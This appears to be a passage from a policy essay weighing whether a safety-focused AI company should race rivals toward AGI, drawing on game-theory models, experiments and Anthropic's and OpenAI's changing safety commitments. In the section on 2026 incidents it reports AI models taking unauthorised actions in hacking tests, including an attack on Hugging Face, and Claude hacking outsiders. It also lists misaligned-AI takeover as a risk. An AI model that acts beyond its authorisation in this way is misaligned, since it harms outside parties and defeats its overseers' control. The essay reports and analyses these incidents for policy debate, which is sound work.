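The argument also holds if speed adds little danger. Amodei thinks researchers learn most from advanced models, which gives some reason to think that time at lower levels of capability is worth less than it seems. But D and d usually come from the same decision. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a paper from the University of Chicago, models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, so a firm that puts more into being first has less left for making its AI safe.

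These favourable conditions also tend not to occur together, because the harder safety is, the more dangerous both a careless rival and haste become. The exception is when a rival skips precautions that are known, cheap and quick. Racing makes the most sense then, because the careful developer can keep its safety edge at full speed. A developer that claims to be in this position should be able to name the precautions.

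All of this assumes that whoever finishes first settles the outcome. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, questions the value of beating a rival to AGI and then standing by while it catches up. If the rival builds its own system a year later with the same 40 percent risk, winning has only delayed that risk, unless the winner used the year to stop the rival or make it safer.

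Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that being first is decisive only if AI leaps from roughly human ability to godlike power almost at once. In that case, though, the winner has no chance to correct its system between one level and the next, and is very unlikely to keep control of it. On this view, finishing first matters most when r and R are both close to 100 percent and the safety edge is close to zero. Alexander may overstate this, since a takeoff lasting several months could give the leader a decisive advantage and still leave it some time to correct mistakes. The safer developer's argument for racing depends on a takeoff of this kind.

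### Is AI an arms race at all?

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the technology's risks, doubts that the incentives favour racing. In Time in 2023, she described a classic arms race, in which two sides spend money on weapons and neither gains an advantage, but neither dares to stop. One side could still, in theory, get ahead and win. With AI, she argued, the winner may be the AI itself, in which case a developer can lose by rushing. She compared this to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person considers sprinting because someone else might sprint and would be less careful.

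Grace wrote that whether a party should speed up depends on how much safety a slower pace buys, how much one party's safety work protects everyone, how bad it is to come second, how much the danger rises as more parties speed up, and how others respond. She also pointed out that the public may have little stake in whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors who want fame and fortune have a large one. This is awkward for a company that claims to race on the world's behalf, because its staff would have reasons to race even if racing didn't benefit the world.

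Five months earlier, Grace (2022) had worked out the game theory in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She begins with an arms race in which a player loses one unit by building, and a player who builds more than the other takes ten units from it. Building is then always the better choice. She next adds a 50 percent chance that building destroys everything, in which case both players lose ten units. A player who builds alone now expects to lose one unit. If both build, each expects to lose six, while a player who holds back as the other builds expects to lose ten. So each should do whatever the other does.

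By the same calculation, each player should build regardless of what the other does if the chance of doom is below 45 percent. Above 90 percent, neither should build, and between those thresholds each should do what the other does. Grace warns that her payoffs are made up, and extinction is surely worse than ten times the cost of some research. If extinction is a loss of a hundred units, a player whose rival holds back should build only when the chance of doom is below about 8 percent. But when the rival is already building, the threshold stays at 90 percent however bad extinction is, because the rival has already exposed both players to doom and, in this game, a second builder adds no danger.

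The best formal reply to Grace builds on this feature. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players deciding when to deploy AGI. A catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally, so the harm cancels out when a player compares leading with following. It gives neither player a reason to wait, however severe it is, and both may deploy even when each expects a net loss from doing so. Tan calls these conditions the "suicide region".

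Tan then lets a player believe that it is safer than its rival. This belief adds a "saviour premium" to the value of going first, equal to the harm the player thinks a catastrophe would do multiplied by the difference between the two players' chances of building safe AI. The people most worried about AI and most distrustful of their rivals' safeguards therefore have the strongest incentive to hurry.

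The reply is sound if the rival is about to deploy regardless. Going first then decides the outcome and adds no danger, so D is 100 points, d is zero, and any edge is enough. That could describe the last day of a race between two finished systems, but it fits the preceding years of research much less well, because a developer's pace in those years affects how much safety work anyone gets done. In Tan's own model, the chance of safe AI rises with time spent on safety research, and Tan concludes that both players deploy too early from society's point of view. So the paper is better at explaining why developers who think they are safer would race than at justifying that choice.

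In another of Grace's examples, racing is a mistake even though the rival is certain to race. She gives unaligned AGI a 7 percent chance of causing doom and a further 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts nothing into safety and would also handle success somewhat worse. The careful developer has a 50 percent chance of winning if it puts everything into speed and no chance if it puts everything into safety, but half the benefit of its safety work passes to the rival. In this model, the careful developer does best to put everything into safety and lose, because a rival's victory with half of full safety is better than its own victory with none.

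Racing in this example raises the rival's risk as well as the developer's own, because it deprives the rival of research that the rival would have used. The result depends heavily on that use. Grace has an imaginary opponent object that the rival might not use the research and might also have worse values. She claims only that the answer depends on quantities that people who talk of an arms race rarely estimate, not that slower is always better.

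A common response is that the companies plainly are racing. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares them to chess champions who mistakenly play aggressive chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Likewise, several cities may be hauling wooden horses through their gates without it being wise for any of them. This fairly answers anyone who infers from the companies' behaviour that racing must be in their interest. It helps less with deciding how to handle a rival that is mistaken and won't listen, since that rival's AI will be just as dangerous. Grace conceded in 2022 that holding back may make no sense against such a rival, although she thought holding back was promising when combined with talking to the other side.

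### A matrix made for states

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, develop the case against racing more systematically. They address the view that a major actor, usually the United States, should speed up to get AGI before its competitors. They grant most of that view's assumptions and then revise its payoffs in three steps. The numbers below are what one actor receives, and only their order within each row matters:

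| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Count the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubt that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Count the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the other side does, even though both sides would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. The bottom row is a stag hunt, in which each side does best by matching the other's choice to race or hold back.

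The first revision rests partly on how much time researchers have. If racing makes AI progress twice as fast, they have half as long to learn from the systems at each level of capability before the next level arrives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also list five routes to catastrophe: takeover by misaligned AI, deliberate misuse, preventive war, a cascade of social breakdowns, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Better alignment by itself removes only the first of these. A developer whose edge is better alignment may therefore have no advantage in preventing the other four, and racing could make them worse whoever wins.

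The next revision assumes that a winner might need a very long lead to dominate everyone else, and that rivals can steal its models, copy them or sabotage its data centres. The final one accounts for the benefits of agreements that both sides can check and enforce.

Much of this applies to states rather than companies, which don't launch preventive wars and can't sign treaties or bomb each other's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim that no race to AGI was yet under way relied on facts such as low government investment. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but the companies clearly do. The point about time still applies to companies, since it holds for anyone who builds AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also say that their arguments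 undermine the view that racing is morally appropriate, which is closer to what a safety-minded company claims.

But the matrix is symmetrical, so neither player has a safety edge. A company that cares only about the total risk would have to work out the last two columns itself. In the matrix, racing together ranks above holding back alone, but for such a company this is true only if D × (R − r) exceeds d. If its edge (R − r) is two points, D is 25 points and haste adds one point of risk (d), the company should hold back even if its rival races. With a 30-point edge, it should race if its rival does, though it may still prefer that neither raced.

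Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what an actor should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They reply that no such certainty exists and that restraint makes the rival less likely to race. The most serious published challenge to this hopeful view is *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026). It models two profit-seeking firms that choose their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the most capable AI gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a pattern that neither firm would gain by leaving alone). If the risk is moderate, both racing and pacing (slowing down so that safety can keep up) are equilibria, as in the stag hunt. If the risk is high, pacing is the only equilibrium.

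So when firms see little danger, one firm's restraint won't persuade the other to hold back. But these firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier to sustain if firms also count the harm to society, as a safety-minded company says it does. It becomes harder if firms can hide their latest systems for a while, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival notices.

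Trust also matters. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Amodei said he would prefer that too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines why firms with such preferences may still fail to stop. In its model, each firm learns only after a delay that the other has stopped, and suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If the suspicion is strong enough, two firms that would both gladly have stopped together keep going until disaster strikes. A developer convinced that its rival is reckless will put a high figure on R and conclude that it should race. If two developers that would have stopped together believe this of each other, both will keep racing because of a mistaken belief.

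## Does one developer's speed make its rivals faster or safer?

As the break-even formula implies, a careful developer gains little by racing if its rivals match its extra speed. If they copy its precautions instead, a rival's victory becomes less dangerous, and the careful developer may do good even if it loses. People who argue that somebody will build the technology anyway overlook both possibilities, because they assume rivals will behave the same way whatever anyone else does.

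### What one more company does

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago and Mattias Polborn of Vanderbilt University study how the number of competitors matters in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Each firm in their model decides once how to split its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. A catastrophe harms every firm, including those that didn't cause it.

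As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. This happens even if the same total resources are just divided among more firms. Anthropic's founding partly fits this case, since its founders had been doing similar work at OpenAI. But Anthropic also attracted new money, which this case doesn't account for.

Once enough firms are competing, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This argument assumes that somebody will build AGI anyway, and it doesn't depend on the firm being safer than its rivals. A purely selfish company would find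 it just as convincing, so a company that repeats it tells us little about its motives.

The same cutoff determines whether giving every firm more resources lowers the risk of doom. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. In a small field they can still lower the risk, because firms spend some of them on safety, but in a crowded field they raise it. The model's results are also more favorable for an entrant that is truly committed to caution. UChicago News reports that a government project that put safety before speed could make private firms more cautious too. A company that has to compete for customers and investors looks more like an ordinary entrant, unless something prevents it from speeding up later.

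Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts illustrative numbers on the effect of entry. Gan's labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, while a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Gan sets up the model so that three labs spend half their computing power on this research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Changing only the number of labs then gives these results:

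| Number of labs | Computing power spent on research | Length of the race | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11 percent | 27.7 months | 53 percent |
| Three | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Four or five | 95 percent | 14.6 months | 81 percent |

Each lab has more reason to hurry when there are more labs, because its speed accounts for a smaller part of the total danger and it has more rivals to take the prize from. The jump from two labs to three depends on Gan's assumption that the total danger at a given pace is the same regardless of the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, labs don't necessarily speed up when another joins, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

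The labs in the table are all equally careful. On these numbers, a third lab could justify its existence by being safer only if it made up for the 22 points of risk that an ordinary third lab adds. Nobody has estimated the real figure, and Gan describes the calibration as a scenario. But the risk from adding another lab still has to be counted, and a developer leaves it out if it compares only its own risk with its rivals'.

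### When one company slows down

A firm in the Chicago model can sometimes gain by promising to go slower. If its rivals believe the promise, they should slow down as well, and everyone can end up better off. The promise has to be credible because, as Gan describes, once all the labs have slowed to the pace that is best for them as a group, each would gain by speeding up again. By the same logic, a company that convinces its rivals it will do whatever it takes to stay in front presumably gives them a reason to hurry.

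In Gan's model, rivals respond only weakly when one lab slows down. If one of the three labs cuts its research from 50 percent of its computing power to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs to 35 percent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57 percent. Gan's equations imply that the risk would fall to about 61 percent even if the rivals did not react, so most of the benefit comes from the first lab's own slowdown. A rule that held all three labs to the same slow pace would lower the risk to 6 percent.

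A smaller slowdown can even make the rivals speed up. When one lab falls back, the others have a better chance of winning the prize. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which favors caution, but they also gain more from each month of extra speed. The reason for caution is stronger only if the prize is large compared with what a lab is worth without it. The prize must be more than three times as large with three labs, and more than fifteen times with five.

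Rivals may also take a while to respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model of pacing, where firms can change speed at any moment, a follower doesn't slow down when the leader does. It races until it has caught up, and then both firms keep to the pace of safety research. A leader that judged the experiment by its rival's first reaction would conclude too early that restraint had failed. A leader may also lose little by testing whether its rival will slow down. In one of their worked examples, a leader slows until its rival catches up, discovers that the rival won't stop racing, and starts racing again. It ends up only about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced throughout. Its lead was small, though, and a company with a longer lead would presumably lose more.

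### Copying whoever does well

The firms in these models calculate what is best for them. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead simulates developers that imitate successful neighbours, which is closer to how a race to the top is supposed to work.

Each simulated developer follows one of two strategies, SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE developers pay for precautions, while UNSAFE developers skip them and advance faster, for example one and a half times as fast. Developers race in pairs for a large prize and split smaller payments along the way in proportion to their speed. An UNSAFE developer may get caught and lose some of this income, or suffer a disaster and lose everything. From time to time, a developer compares its total winnings with a neighbour's and, if the neighbour has done better, probably adopts the neighbour's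 strategy.

Suppose the prize is close enough to matter much more than the income along the way, and UNSAFE developers are one and a half times as fast. Developers would all be better off playing SAFE together when the chance of disaster is above about 33 percent. But between that point and about 78 percent, UNSAFE still spreads, because an UNSAFE developer that meets a SAFE one takes the whole prize and others copy it.

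This result holds whether every developer competes with every other or each competes with four neighbours on a grid. UNSAFE play becomes much rarer when a few developers have far more connections than the rest, but this improvement almost vanishes if the simulation divides each developer's winnings by its number of connections. This suggests that well-connected developers have this effect because they take part in more races, earn more in total, and so attract more imitators.

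Cimpeanu and colleagues then turn some developers, starting with the best connected, into "safety zealots" that never skip precautions. When the prize is close and the chance of disaster is 50 percent, this sharply reduces UNSAFE play across the network. When the prize is very distant, a single zealot in the best-connected position is usually enough to convert everybody, even in a population of a thousand. But when the prize is close, giving the zealots extra money or speed doesn't make up for having too few of them.

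This result is a problem for a company that thinks it must be fast to be influential, because the zealots' influence comes from their position and from never cutting corners. We shouldn't conclude much more from it, since the simulated developers are programs that copy each other and differ only in their connections, not in their values or their skill at making AI safe. The real frontier is a handful of companies that nearly all compete with one another, so it resembles the fully connected population, in which no developer is better connected than the rest.

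### A race between paid players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar game for money. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, nearly all of whom finished the game. Each player ran a company in a race against one other player. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half.

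Unsafe also paid more immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If the players chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, but might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. For a winner who had always played Unsafe, the risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner who had played Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

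Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that players would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, and that players' general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how the first players behaved.

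They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to their opponents. When the race was roughly level, players who had just played Safe had about 1.9 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their opponent had just played Unsafe. This may overstate the effect, because some pairs could have been more reckless than others throughout. In an analysis that allowed for this, the ratio fell to about 1.3, which could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

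The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker still. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant, and it isn't significant in a similar analysis that ignores players' first-round choices. Among players who had just played Unsafe, the pattern disappears or slightly reverses. If developers that fall behind do become more reckless, a careful developer that pulls ahead will raise R, the danger of a rival's victory, which is the danger it is racing to avoid. The experiment gives some reason to worry about that, but I would not base a policy on it.

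The design also limits how far the result applies to companies. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people behave without competition. Neither player was inherently safer than the other. A setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. With only two players, each can respond directly to the other, but among five or six companies, one that slows down to reward a careful rival also helps the reckless ones.

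### ChatGPT's early release

The best-documented case of a safety-minded company hurrying a rival involves an unreleased product. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 and later said it had held the model back to do safety research, Inside Retail reports. OpenAI was working on similar tools and at one point considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, rumours of Anthropic's project prompted Altman to tell staff in mid-November 2022 to build a chatbot as fast as they could. One person recalled that they suddenly had to "ship this in two weeks". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and it became the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

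This account relies on unnamed people, and March was only a date that OpenAI had considered. If it is accurate, Anthropic's existence brought the launch forward by three or four months. OpenAI already had the underlying technology, so the earlier launch did not necessarily bring powerful AI forward by as much. But the launch showed every other company how large the market was, so its indirect effect could well have been greater. Anthropic's restraint probably delayed popular chatbots for part of 2022. It stopped working once OpenAI suspected that Claude was coming, because Altman could not know how long Anthropic would wait.

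Barrington Hills Observer's *The Race to Dominate A.I* (2023) describes a longer pattern, in which founders who believed that they alone had the morals and skill to keep AI safe fell out and started new labs. It concludes that each split pushed the companies to go faster. This is a journalistic judgement, and it leaves open what the founders would have done otherwise. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it faster or persuaded it to be more careful.

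### Which practices did rivals copy?

The published safety framework is the best example of a safety practice that AI developers may have copied from a rival. In it, a company says what dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta published a framework and xAI a draft in February 2025.

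The order fits Amodei's story, and the documents closely resemble each other. But the companies also faced other pressures. METR (then called ARC Evals), a nonprofit that tests AI models, was promoting this kind of policy to the whole industry. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish frameworks in time for a third summit in February 2025. That promise explains the timing of Meta's and xAI's documents better than imitation does. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably have published something anyway, perhaps later or in vaguer terms. Anthropic's most important contribution may have been to give governments a working example to cite.

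One company's weak safeguards can also lead another to relax its own. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Outside evaluation is a weaker example, because Anthropic didn't clearly lead. OpenAI let ARC Evals test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and ARC Evals was testing an early version of Claude at about the same time. In August 2024 both companies signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute on the same day. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It calls for every signatory to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator, internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, and a board committee to oversee the results. The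 accord is voluntary and has no penalties, as Gan notes. Because the companies signed together at the White House, it is better evidence of what a government can arrange than of what one company's example can achieve.

Evaluators embedded in AI companies could affect speed as well as safety. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that they could reveal how far unreleased models have advanced, which would make it harder to secretly break an agreement to slow down. A careful company that persuaded its rivals to accept such evaluators would help the whole industry in a way that extra speed could not.

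Support for state laws spread least among rivals. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before the governor signed it. OpenAI didn't follow, and in August it had urged the governor to let companies satisfy the state's requirements by complying with federal or European ones. But SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks whether or not they supported the law, so companies that would have dropped the practice now have to keep it up. If Anthropic's support helped the law to pass, that support may have changed rivals' behavior more than its example did, though nobody can be confident that the law would have failed without it.

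Altman, Hassabis and Musk also soon voiced support for Amodei's September 2026 call for pacing, according to Fudenberg and Koh. This support too had earlier causes. Hassabis had conditionally supported a pause since January, and 1,386 employees of frontier companies had signed a statement on pacing in July. A company that supports a joint slowdown also gives up nothing until the others agree to one.

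These cases make it likely that Anthropic sped up the adoption of some practices, especially safety frameworks. They don't show that it had to be ahead of its rivals to do so, since OpenAI had the most capable model on the market when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Rivals that copy a careful company's safety work may speed up their research as a result. If all three labs in Gan's model raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5 percent to 25, they also raise their research share from 50 percent to 75, because each month of delay now prevents less danger. The risk of catastrophe still falls from 75 percent to about 54, slightly lower than the 57 percent that results when one lab alone almost stops its research. A rule binding every lab does far better than either strategy. The comparison also exaggerates how much the labs would speed up, because labs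 that spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety and 75 percent on research have none left to serve their customers.

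## Can a developer stay safer while it races, and can it judge its own edge?

A safety edge can shrink during a race if the careful developer starts to behave more like its rivals. Nobody can directly measure the developer's own risk, r, or its rival's, R, so a developer that races because it believes it is safer relies on an estimate mostly from its own staff. Anthropic has left the fullest record on both points, and OpenAI's record is similar in several ways.

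### From safety team to front-runner

Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some of her sources also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei. Zarkesh describes how the company has since moved from doubting whether to do capabilities research to pushing the frontier. In September 2026, Karpf described Anthropic as winning the race and "beating OpenAI at its own game".

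Changing its mind about speed doesn't by itself make Anthropic less careful. But growth has changed who works there. Most early employees came from the AI safety community, and the company now has more than 5,000 staff and public shareholders. Three former employees and two other people who know the company told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remains true to its vision. Five people, most of them unnamed, can't settle what the culture of such a large company is like, so its written commitments are better evidence.

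### What Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, doesn't include that commitment.

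The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from its much more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. For example, a developer whose AI could dramatically speed up AI research should make a strong argument that neither its users, its staff, nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe. Anthropic hopes to spread these standards by example and through policy work, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

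Anthropic's reason for withdrawing the promise is essentially the argument for staying ahead. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would "set the pace", and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety work. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore made the change before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and keeping up.

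Three promises about competitors remain:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
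- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these covers a close race against a careless rival, so Anthropic has no stated duty to delay in one, however high the risk. Both duties to delay also depend on good evidence about competitors, whose newest models are usually secret, so uncertainty favours carrying on. If CA23 is right that Anthropic will have less than a month of lead to use up, the first promise may never apply.

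The new policy requires least of Anthropic in a close race with reckless rivals, which is where the case for racing should be strongest. If Anthropic's own risk (r) rises whenever its rivals' risk (R) does, its safety edge may stay small however dangerous the rivals become.

Anthropic had made its promise conditional long before 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes an escape clause in the policy. In 2023 the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The policy's second version, from October 2024, widened it to cover any case where a developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

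Williams and Freund disliked the 2026 change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also accept that the collective action problem is real. But many people had taken the promise as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

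The escape clause and the new policy have different defaults. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals were lax. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. This changes Anthropic's default from caution to continuing when nobody knows what rivals are doing.

Racing can weaken a developer's security. Anthropic once committed to protecting future models well enough to stop a state from stealing their weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. That standard is now only a recommendation for the industry. If a careless developer can steal the model, Anthropic's own care protects the world much less, and its lead may even help the developer that stole from it.

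Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards, and it added some new duties. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report assessing the overall danger. If it decides to go ahead largely because other companies' AI is dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must both approve. It must also acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, which should make it harder to excuse that risk by comparing itself with other companies. It also sets public safety goals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system that looks for ways around its safeguards against biological weapons.

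Under the old policy, Anthropic also had a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it could force the company into expensive safeguards or a pause. The new policy weakens that incentive, but Anthropic still sets the thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, revises the threshold for automated AI research for the second time since February. Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly helps to double the pace of AI progress. It won't consider the threshold crossed if AI is doing much of the work but overall progress is steady because other sources of progress have slowed.

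Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which has proved difficult to define. That explanation is reasonable, but a company under competitive pressure is still redefining the threshold as its models get closer to it. The July version also includes a statement, first added in similar form in April, that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in circumstances its other promises don't cover. Including this statement is better than leaving it out, but it doesn't commit the company to anything.

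### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI's commitments have weakened in similar ways. When it set up the team under Sutskever and Leike in 2023, it promised them a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing unnamed people, that the team had never received its promised share of computing power.

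In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that let it relax its safeguards in response to a careless rival. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly, and judge that relaxing would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic had widened its own escape clause six months earlier. It would have been hard to tell from these two clauses alone which company was safer.

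In 2026 both companies behaved better than their weakened promises required. Their models had taken unauthorised actions during tests of hacking ability, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that both took steps to pause training while they investigated. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI described another halt, from 20 September to 1 October, and said that it now prepares evidence-based safety arguments for its models. But it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. These pauses followed incidents that had alarmed the whole industry, which makes stopping easier to defend, so they are weaker evidence of whether either company would stop on a warning sign that only its own staff could see.

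Anthropic may still have its edge after all this, as a defender could argue, since an edge is a difference and rivals have loosened their commitments too. But if r and R both rise by five points, the world is five points worse off even though the edge stays the same. In the formula, that increase belongs in d, the danger racing adds, to the extent that racing caused it.

### Two lists of nine

Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, made the most detailed public case that Anthropic's conduct no longer fits its reputation. Mowshowitz sums up Calvin's question as "what even is Anthropic?" Calvin's nine items included the spending on chips, computing power and automated research, and a claim that Claude already "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks. He also cited version 3 of the scaling policy and said that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker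 compliance framework, which has no binding rules about models used only inside the company.

Calvin's most serious charge about honesty concerned a letter to Congress. Anthropic had written that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as a misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from this claim. For a company whose influence depends on telling the public how dangerous AI is, explaining away its own model's attacks is worse than an ordinary public relations mistake. Calvin's list ended with the remark about second place and the draft bill. The list as a whole describes a company that spends heavily on winning and keeps weakening the rules that might make it stop.

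Amodei replied on 21 October by listing nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially while making AI safer. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes the most impressive one. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of cyber defence partners could use them. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He defended the compliance framework and the changes to the scaling policy as necessary for flexibility, and counted the letter among the things Anthropic could have handled better.

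Some of his other examples are harder to interpret. Anthropic supports export controls and refuses to sell to companies based in China, which costs it sales but also slows competitors. It gave 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, which has no obvious effect on how carefully it trains AI. It also clashed with the American defence department by refusing to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that the department then cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Anthropic's app then rose to the top of Apple's download chart, so the refusal also brought it customers.

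Amodei pointed out that a suspicious reader could find an ulterior motive for each decision, but together his examples make it hard to believe that Anthropic cares only about money. The argument for racing, however, needs evidence that the company will give up its position when safety requires it. In most of his nine decisions, Anthropic gave up revenue or political favour instead. The Mythos delay is the best evidence, although it held back a finished product, and Amodei didn't say that work on its successor had stopped. Anthropic has since delayed its next big training run. Both delays count against Zarkesh's complaint that staff needed very strong reasons for anything that might let the company fall behind, but they don't refute it, because Anthropic was at or near the front each time.

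### A stake in rivals' faults

Zarkesh argues that if Anthropic races because it doesn't trust others to lead, its safety case for speed weakens as its opinion of them improves. So the company has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its rivals' intentions. This can happen without anyone lying, if staff pass on stories about a rival's failures more readily than stories about its good behaviour, and examine the good behaviour more suspiciously.

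A moderate bias can reverse the decision. Suppose the true figures are 12 percent for r and 15 percent for R. If racing raises the developer's chance of winning by 25 points and adds one point of risk, the developer needs an edge of four points and has only three, so it shouldn't race. But suppose its staff underestimate r at 10 percent and overestimate R at 20 percent. With an apparent edge of ten points, they will conclude that racing lowers the risk by one and a half points, when it actually raises it by a quarter of a point.

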